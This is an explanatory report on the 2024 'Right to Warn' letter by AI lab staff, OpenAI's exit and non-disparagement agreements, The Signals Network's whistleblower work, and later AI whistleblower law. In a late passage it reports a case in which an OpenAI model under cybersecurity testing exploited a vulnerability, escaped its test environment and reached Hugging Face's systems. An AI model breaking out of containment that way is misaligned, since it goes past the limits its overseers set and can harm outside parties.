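# Delphine Halgand-Mishra's response to the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by AI lab staff

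## OpenAI's exit agreements and the June 2024 letter

Delphine Halgand-Mishra is executive director of The Signals Network (TSN), a nonprofit founded in 2017. Halgand-Mishra (2025) describes its mission as protecting sources and whistleblowers who take information of public importance to the press. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter was directly relevant to TSN's work because its signatories asked companies not to punish staff who share concerns about AI risk with outsiders.

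Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The letter came less than three weeks after the first detailed report of what OpenAI made departing staff sign. The paperwork combined a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information and is common in the technology industry, with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI backed both with the threat of a clawback, which meant taking back vested equity, the share in the company's value that an employee had already earned.

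### What departing staff had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper uncovered the terms for Vox, a news site. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement on 17 May, and on 22 May Vox published the paperwork itself, drawn from hundreds of leaked pages.

An employee who resigned from OpenAI received a separation letter and a contract called the General Release and Separation Agreement. The letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose any vested "units", the form in which OpenAI granted equity. By signing the release, the employee also promised never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed. A contract normally needs consideration, something of value that each side gives the other, and an employer who wants a departing employee's silence can offer severance pay. OpenAI offered nothing new in return,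 only the equity that the employee had already earned.

The agreement barred former staff from mentioning it, so those who complied could not explain their silence, and colleagues still at the company had no warning of what they would face when they left. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned in May 2024, outsiders guessed at the reasons for days. Piper attributed the guessing to the silence of everyone who had worked at OpenAI.

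In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days rather than sixty. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within the seven days. A second asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that refusal could affect the equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

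Most departing employees signed. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead threatened to bar him from selling them. Owners of equity in a private company must usually wait to sell until the company holds a tender offer, in which it lets current and former staff sell. In the later documents, OpenAI told this employee that he could not take part in any future tender offer unless he signed. He would still own the units, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had clawed nothing back, but he would have no way to turn them into money.

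OpenAI claimed this authority under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. The documents repeated the 60-day rule and also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who could sell in a tender. An employee who signed everything on time therefore still depended on the company's goodwill, which is partly why former staff told Vox that backing down on any single clause would not reassure them much.

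### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He declined to sign the exit agreement. Kokotajlo recalled telling OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. The company accepted his decision. He understood from its paperwork and emails that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days.

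Published figures for the equity differ. Kokotajlo's first public account, an 11 May comment on the online forum LessWrong, gave no dollar amount. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, quotes his estimate there that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He then told the New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald also carried, that it was worth roughly US$1.7 million. A later TIME profile put it at about $2 million.

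The $1.7 million figure is more likely to be right, since it comes from Kokotajlo himself and is consistent with the percentage. He had explained that the 85% was a share of the family's total wealth, including the equity. If $1.7 million was 85%, the total was $2.0 million, and the family had about $0.3 million without the equity. TIME's number is therefore closer to the family's total wealth than to the value of the equity, though it may just be a looser estimate.

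It is less clear that Kokotajlo ever lost the money. Piper wrote on 17 May that he had had to surrender it, but on 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's units and never would. Both statements could be true. If the 60 days ran from his departure, his April resignation put the deadline at 31 May or later, and OpenAI had reversed its policy by then. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who became Kokotajlo's unpaid lawyer, later wrote that the equity had been restored. Either way, when Kokotajlo refused to sign, he had every reason to think that the money was gone.

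One restriction survived his refusal. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement on joining OpenAI, and it still applied after he left.

### The apology and the release of former staff

Within a day of Piper's first report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision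 dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox published on 22 May made that ignorance harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the clawback clauses, on 10 April 2023. A signature does not prove that the signatory read every clause, and chief executives sign many documents. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, though Kwon apologised for the distress caused. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and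 filed the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so his testimony came from one side of the dispute.

Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to a message seen by Bloomberg and reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

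Some emails released former employees more fully than others. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, quoted one in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because intentions can change. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before leavers had equity to lose, received an email that did release him from the non-disparagement provision. He could now criticise OpenAI, but he still had a duty not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he wrote to the company for permission before mentioning it. Beth Barnes, another former employee, pointed out that under her agreement only a document signed by both parties could change its terms, which left the legal force of an email uncertain.

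Few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement terms. AIWI counts five, compared with an estimate of more than 500 who may have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay from the following weeks, treated the small number of confirmations as a reason for concern. Schlatter's predicament suggests a more innocent explanation. Piper, who had stayed in touch with about half a dozen former employees, reported that all of them had been released and that she was confident the release had gone out widely.

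### What the letter asked for

Of the eleven OpenAI signatories, five former employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of them still worked at the company. The letter's other two signatories came from Google DeepMind: Ramana Kumar, a former employee, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda said he had no particular warning to give about any employer and had signed partly to show that the demands did not concern OpenAI alone. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

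The signatories argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They reasoned that as long as governments lack effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to make four commitments.

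1. **Criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not retaliate by interfering with vested economic benefits. This answered the OpenAI exit agreements almost clause by clause, and the phrase "hindering any vested economic benefit" is broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation.
2. **Anonymous reporting.** A company would set up a process through which current and former staff could raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. The anonymity had to be verifiable, so that staff need not take the employer's word for it.
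3. **Open criticism.** A company would let staff raise such concerns with the same three recipients or with the public, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Confidential information.** A company would not retaliate against staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first wherever one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily. Until a company created such a process, they wanted staff to keep the freedom to go to the public.

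Hilton explained in a statement why the signatories wanted the fourth commitment even after OpenAI backed down in May. The contracts staff signed on joining OpenAI had also put their vested equity at risk if they were dismissed for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited OpenAI with withdrawing that clause too, but an employee who disclosed confidential information could still expect to be fired and sued for damages. Hilton ended by referring employees who wanted to learn about whistleblowing to TSN and other resources.

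The fourth commitment also drew the most resistance. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections must exist but argued that this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that disclosures from a leading laboratory could be dangerous. He also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that, in her experience, colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay them. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, called the first three commitments uncontroversial and thought the fourth went too far.

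"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wrote, because they put the internal process first and asked staff to reveal no more than necessary. Achiam still had a point, since the signatories didn't specify how to judge whether a process is adequate or has failed, or who decides. In practice, the employee with the grievance would often make that judgment.

### OpenAI's reply, and Newton's complaint

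OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for employees and a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The hotline partly met the second commitment, but it was internal, whereas the signatories had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. Held's statement did not address confidential disclosures. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

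The technology journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic to the signatories but thought they offered little substance. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Newton noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times story concerned a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran it without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. Newton also criticized people who write such letters for failing to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and for saying little about what safe development would look like.

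Newton acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might forbid them to say more. Kokotajlo confirmed this on *Hard Fork*, the podcast that Newton co-hosts, where, according to Gazetteer SF, he called it "tricky" to give details while OpenAI's confidentiality terms still applied to him. He had agreed to those terms on joining, and neither his refusal in April nor the company's retreat in May changed them. Barnes, drawing on her own case, explained that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what an employee saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. People whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement clauses could therefore give their opinions of the company publicly, but they still could not provide the evidence that Newton wanted.

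That reply addresses only half of the complaint. Kokotajlo also argued on the podcast that people can see the dangers of advanced AI from public information, without knowing OpenAI's secrets. If he is right, confidentiality cannot explain why the signatories said so little about what safe development would involve.

Lessig, who by mid-June represented fifteen former OpenAI employees, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, so an employer cannot withhold them to obtain a non-disparagement agreement. He thought Kokotajlo was free to talk, but his clients still worried about liability, and he was considering a lawsuit and new legislation on their behalf. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements.

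## What Halgand-Mishra said about AI insiders

Halgand-Mishra is not known to have commented publicly on the Right to Warn letter or on OpenAI's exit agreements. She spoke about AI insiders at a journalism festival less than seven weeks before the letter and at a conference eighteen days after it, and in 2026 she published a warning to whistleblowers about chatbots. Jennifer Gibson, then TSN's legal director, made the organization's remarks on OpenAI itself.

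Halgand-Mishra studied at Sciences Po in Paris, covered economics for *Le Monde* and other French publications, and later worked as a press attaché at the French embassy in the United States. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Delphine Halgand, U.S. Director, Reporters Without Borders*, she became director of the press freedom group's Washington office in December 2011. *Delphine Halgand-Mishra*, a biography from the film festival Millennium Docs Against Gravity, says she was the group's North America director for six years and received a 2017 award for helping American journalists detained abroad.

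### How TSN supports whistleblowers

At the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, Italy, in April 2023, Halgand-Mishra explained that TSN protects whistleblowers before, during and after publication of what they tell journalists. "Most of the whistleblowers we protect are sent to us by journalists," she said, according to The Signals Network's *TSN, whistleblowers speak at International Journalism Festival* (2023). Her 2025 conference slides, in *GIJN 2025*, list legal and psychological support, checks on physical and online security, temporary safe houses, career help and a fund for direct financial aid. TIME journalist Billy Perrigo explained in *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers* that TSN has also given sources secure communications technology.

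One example is Daniel Motaung, who had moderated content for Facebook and became a source for Perrigo's reporting on the company's African moderators. TSN gave him independent legal advice and, after publication, psychological support. The legal advice had to be independent because a publisher's lawyers act for the publisher, whose interests can differ from its source's. The dispute also continued after TIME published *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* in February 2022. By May, Facebook's parent company, Meta, faced a lawsuit in Kenya, and in February 2023 a judge there blocked its attempt to avoid a trial, according to press coverage listed in The Signals Network's *TSN in the News & Events*.

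### The conference panels

On 19 April 2024, four weeks before Piper's first report on the exit agreements, Halgand-Mishra returned to Perugia to moderate a panel on how journalists could prepare for AI whistleblowers. The panel included Gibson, Perrigo and two well-known whistleblowers, Frances Haugen and Tyler Shultz. Haugen had given Facebook's internal documents to the Wall Street Journal in 2021, and Shultz had helped expose the unreliable blood tests of the startup Theranos. Halgand-Mishra told the audience she was certain that "what we will know tomorrow about what's going on in A.I." would "come from insiders, from whistleblowers", according to The Signals Network's *TSN discusses how journalists can prepare for A.I. whistleblowers*.

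Perrigo wrote a couple of weeks later that no big whistleblower had yet emerged from a leading AI laboratory, so the prediction was based on precedents from other companies. The leak of OpenAI's exit papers in May and the letter in June soon supported part of it, but the public learned much more from them about OpenAI as an employer than about its technology.

The prediction is the only remark that TSN's account quotes from Halgand-Mishra. The panellists described the barriers to speaking out. Haugen said that whistleblowers are traumatised by the experience, and that most journalists hesitate to refer a source to a lawyer because they fear an outsider will jeopardise the reporting. She preferred TSN to an individual attorney because TSN does not work on contingency, where the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client wins. This matters a good deal for AI insiders, since a warning about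 risky but legal conduct seldom leads to a payout.

Shultz wished that TSN had existed when he came forward, and spoke of the value of financial aid, free legal counsel, psychological help and an introduction to the right reporters. Perrigo thought that as technologies grow more complex, fewer people know enough to expose what is wrong with them. An employer can also find a whistleblower more easily in a small group. Antoine Deltour, who leaked documents on tax avoidance in Luxembourg and sits on TSN's board, had told the 2023 panel that anonymity was the best option for whistleblowers because it was the only one that left their lives unaffected. If only a handful of people knew about a failed safety test, a whistleblower among them might not be able to stay anonymous.

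Gibson was concerned about surveillance. She cited research showing that tech workers had grown more reluctant to speak out, partly because they feared that employers were monitoring them, including with new AI tools, and she expected AI to make this worse. The evidence since then is mixed. Requests for TSN's help more than tripled in 2025, according to The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026). This suggests that workers are not falling silent, although frightened people also have more reason to ask for help.

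Halgand-Mishra's next panel came after the letter, but TSN had chosen its subject, how to prepare for AI whistleblowers, before the letter appeared. The Signals Network's May newsletter, *Celebrating the whistleblowers risking everything to make the world safer* (2024), scheduled the session for 22 June at the Investigative Reporters and Editors conference in Anaheim, California. The other speakers were Erika Cheung, also a Theranos whistleblower, and Garance Burke, an investigative journalist at the Associated Press. According to The Signals Network's *OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024), they discussed what motivates AI whistleblowers, the risks they face and the measures that can protect them. That summary quotes none of the three and does not mention the letter.

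In 2025 Halgand-Mishra appeared at SXSW with Perrigo and Sophie Zhang, a whistleblower and former Facebook data scientist. The speakers recalled that most revelations of wrongdoing in tech had come from insiders, according to The Signals Network's *New journalist training, TSN in Forbes and more uncovered*. This claim is narrower than the Perugia prediction and easier to defend, because companies rarely volunteer evidence of their own misconduct.

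### Gibson's argument about regulation

In July 2024, after OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Gibson called the news that the company was using "illegal NDAs" to restrict staff "awful, but not surprising". The whistleblowers alleged that the NDAs were illegal, but no regulator or court had ruled on this at that point. Gibson added that AI regulation was bound to fail unless it protected the people working inside the companies, because they know best what is going wrong.

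She had made the same case at length early that year, before the public knew about the exit agreements. *A.I. regulations doomed to fail without whistleblower protections* (Gibson, 2024) began with technology companies' use of trade secrecy and confidentiality to keep information from the public. This secrecy worsens what she called the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law, because lawmakers who cannot see what is changing fall further behind. Whistleblowers are often the only people who can close the gap. Her main examples were Haugen, whose disclosures led to government investigations, and Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who leaked documents on how the company lobbied governments. She concluded that AI laws should protect whistleblowers from retaliation and that AI companies should build internal channels that encourage staff to raise concerns.

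Regulators have other ways to learn about a company, such as audits and mandatory reports, so Gibson's argument depends on what insiders can add. Auditors answer the questions someone has thought to ask, largely from records the company supplies, while an insider can disclose something nobody knew to ask about. Haugen's documents showed how much Facebook already knew about the harm its products did, which no outside measurement of the harm could have established. Similarly, an auditor testing the safety of a model would have had no reason to read OpenAI's exit agreements.

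Auditors also check whether a company meets a standard, and a dangerous practice may not breach that standard. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on a draft California report recommended protecting whistleblowers who disclose risks to public safety even when no company policy has been violated. Gibson praised the European Union's whistleblowing directive, her model for legislation, as a good start. But by her description it requires channels for reporting breaches of EU rules, which would leave out much of the lawful but risky conduct that the letter's signatories wanted to discuss.

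"Doomed to fail" is still too strong. Facebook and Uber show how much insiders can contribute, but neither case shows how well regulators would do with thorough audits and no whistleblowers. Aviation is a better test, because government inspectors already oversee it closely. The US Federal Aviation Administration received more than 11 times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024 as in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in TSN's July newsletter, and it opened a new investigation because of what whistleblowers revealed. Inspectors plainly still needed insiders. The rise in reports doesn't mean that faults rose as much, since Boeing was under heavy public scrutiny that year and employees may have become more willing to report.

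One of TSN's own cases suggests how insider evidence and testing work together. Joshua Farinella, the general manager of a shrimp factory in India, gave journalists evidence of food-safety and labour abuses, and TSN helped him file reports with US agencies. The Food and Drug Administration then refused shipments after tests found veterinary drugs in the shrimp. Farinella's evidence gave officials a reason to look at a particular factory, and they had grounds to act once the test results came in. An AI employee's warning about a model would be much less useful to a government that could not test the model.

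### The warning about chatbots

*Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (Halgand-Mishra, 2026) identifies a barrier that arises before a whistleblower has contacted a regulator or a reporter. People who are thinking of speaking out need advice, and many now ask a chatbot, which cannot promise them confidentiality. Several whistleblowers had recently come to TSN because ChatGPT recommended it. Halgand-Mishra was proud of the recommendation but worried about how much they had told the chatbot to get it.

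Her main concerns were that companies keep the conversations and that courts can order them to hand the conversations over. A Stanford study of six large US providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that all of them use chat data by default to train their models. In a copyright case, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to produce user logs, and an employer in a dispute with a whistleblower could ask for the same kind of record. Dave Jochnowitz, an employment lawyer whom TSN had interviewed, warned that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, might not cover the chat even if the whistleblower later gave it to a lawyer.

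US judge Jed Rakoff ruled along those lines in *United States v. Heppner*. Federal agents had found 31 documents on a criminal defendant's devices that he had generated with a consumer AI service. He argued that they were confidential because he had later shared them with his lawyers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI chatbots are not your lawyer* (2026) reported that Rakoff found "not remotely any basis" for a claim of privilege. Business Today's *Your chats with AI chatbot could land you in trouble* (2026) reported that another judge, Anthony Patti, ruled in favour of a woman who had used ChatGPT while representing herself. Most people who are still deciding whether to speak out are not representing themselves in a lawsuit, so they should not count on the second ruling.

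In the mid-2000s, Yahoo helped the Chinese government identify activists who used its services, and China imprisoned them. Halgand-Mishra's deeper fear was that this could happen again, and she thought AI companies now know far more about their users than an email or internet address. She does not mention that the danger is greater for staff at the AI companies themselves. An OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT how to report OpenAI would be giving their employer a draft of the complaint. Asking a rival's chatbot would avoid that, but typing in confidential details could itself breach an NDA.

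Jochnowitz described a more ordinary problem in *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI*. He told TSN's Sandrine Rastello that a growing share of prospective clients used AI to write everything from case summaries to their first emails. He received near-identical messages promising his firm a winning case instead of each person's own account of what had happened and how they felt.

Halgand-Mishra told whistleblowers to use end-to-end encrypted apps and to consult an expert lawyer, but expert help is scarce. In 2024 TSN, which has an annual budget of about $1 million, received 151 requests and supported 40 whistleblowers, or roughly one for every four requests. In 2025 the number of people who contacted it rose by 268%, while the number it supported almost doubled. At those rates, it would have received about 556 requests and supported just under 80 whistleblowers, or roughly one for every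 seven requests. Technology and AI together accounted for 11% of the cases, which would be fewer than ten. Some of the people TSN did not take on may have needed only a referral. The others still had questions, and a chatbot would answer them immediately and for free.

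## What has changed for AI whistleblowers since the letter

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, to press for an investigation into OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with employees. They had already filed a complaint with the agency. The Washington Post broke the story, and the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, shared a copy of their letter with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

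The SEC does not regulate AI safety, but its Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The whistleblowers' law firm set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
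- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained these terms.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

An eligible whistleblower may receive a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

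The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for the improper ones and make it correct its culture of secrecy and tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI had already withdrawn its exit terms by then, but the lawyers had a precedent in the SEC's first case of this kind. In 2015, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact the staff who had signed.

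OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to talk to regulators since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. There is no public sign that the SEC has acted on the complaint, but it still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

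### When the danger is legal

The Right to Warn signatories were worried mainly about conduct that no law forbade. Suppose an employee in California believes that their company released a model after inadequate safety tests. The company had promised better tests, but no law required them. Five sets of rules might help:

| Rules | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
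| SEC whistleblower rules | People with information for the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Protection from retaliation; a share of the penalties collected |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Breaches of any law or regulation | Government agencies; managers or colleagues with power to investigate | Damages and court orders; a state fine of up to $10,000 |
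| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general; federal authorities; managers or colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders and legal costs |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | Substantial and specific dangers; security flaws; breaches of law | Government officials; people inside the company | A legal claim that an arbitration clause cannot block |
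| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law | The company; authorities; the public in limited cases | Protection from retaliation under national law |

The SEC would be interested only if the broken promise had misled investors. The employee might have a fraud to report if the company had assured investors that it ran the tests, but probably not if it had made the promise only to the public. Section 1102.5 is broader because it covers every kind of law, but it still requires a violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies this requirement as the most important gap in California's general statute.

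Under SB 53, skipping the tests in the example can itself be illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The term means a company with revenue above $500 million a year that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company breaks the law if it promises the tests in its framework and then skips them, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Any of its employees could then report the breach under section 1102.5. According to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition in late January 2026. Other companies have probably met it since by training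 newer models.

If the company had made its promise in a speech or a blog post, the employee would have to rely on SB 53's separate protection for reports of danger, which is much narrower. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read those words. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A model that taught terrorists to build conventional explosives would not qualify.

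Earlier drafts also protected contractors and board members, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them. San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for the change. TSN had supported an early draft, and Margaux Ewen, the director of its Whistleblower Protection Program, told the paper that TSN found it "concerning that the scope of who can be a protected whistleblower was narrowed". Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, a serious omission because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The change affected employees less, since those outside the safety teams can still report breaches of the law.

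Under SB 53, an employee who qualifies can report a catastrophic danger before it causes harm, and needs reasonable cause rather than proof. San Francisco Public Press overstated the problem when it described the law as protecting most warnings only after someone has been hurt, though most of the "critical safety incidents" in the statute do involve actual harm.

An employee in New York would be in a stronger position. State law there protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a threat to one person can be enough. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. On 10 June, TSN and 21 other organisations wrote to Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, urging him to prioritise it.

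Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can be prompted to carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the test results and releases the model anyway. The damage would be far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, but an employee could report it under the federal bill, which sets no minimum for deaths or damage. The bill would also prevent companies from enforcing contracts in which staff signed away their right to report. It would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms, including some of the long-range fears that led people to sign the Right to Warn letter.

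Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a more recent case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

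In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. In October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass the original bill. SB 53's future is also uncertain, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

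The EU's 2019 directive protects a much wider group of people, but their reports must still concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act makes such a breach easier to show. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, a code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act and includes a chapter on safety and security for frontier developers. Inadequate tests might therefore amount to a breach. In late 2025, the EU also launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI.

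Of the five, only EU law protects some people who go public. It protects them if they have already reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is close to the Right to Warn letter's request that companies tolerate public disclosure once other processes have failed. But an employee in San Francisco may benefit little, because OpenAI applies these terms only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees.

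### The trade-secret objection

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if a law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers.

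The worry has some basis. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one employee who knew them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Lawmakers can address most of this objection by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company, as SB 53 and the federal bill do. California also exempts whistleblowers' reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. With those limits, the case for excluding contractors is weak, because a contractor who tells the attorney general about a danger reveals no more than an employee who does the same.

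Reporting a danger that breaks no law still carries a risk that reporting a crime does not. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee in the example would not clearly have that immunity if the company had broken no law.

Limiting protection to official channels also leaves out people who take information to the press, whom TSN was founded to help. This limit is harder to defend because officials cannot always act on what they hear. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could use the protected channel, see nothing happen and have no protected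 way of telling anyone else.

### What the companies now promise

Companies can promise their staff more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

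OpenAI (2026) replaced it in January with a longer policy that deals directly with AI safety. Staff and contractors may raise any good-faith concern that the company's products could harm customers, third parties or society. Such concerns include gaps in launch processes and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules. The employee in the example could use this policy even if no one had broken a law.

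OpenAI's Compliance team, with relevant experts, would then check whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. It could pass the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not treat this process as a formal investigation. An employee who thought the right people had knowingly made a bad decision might get no further.

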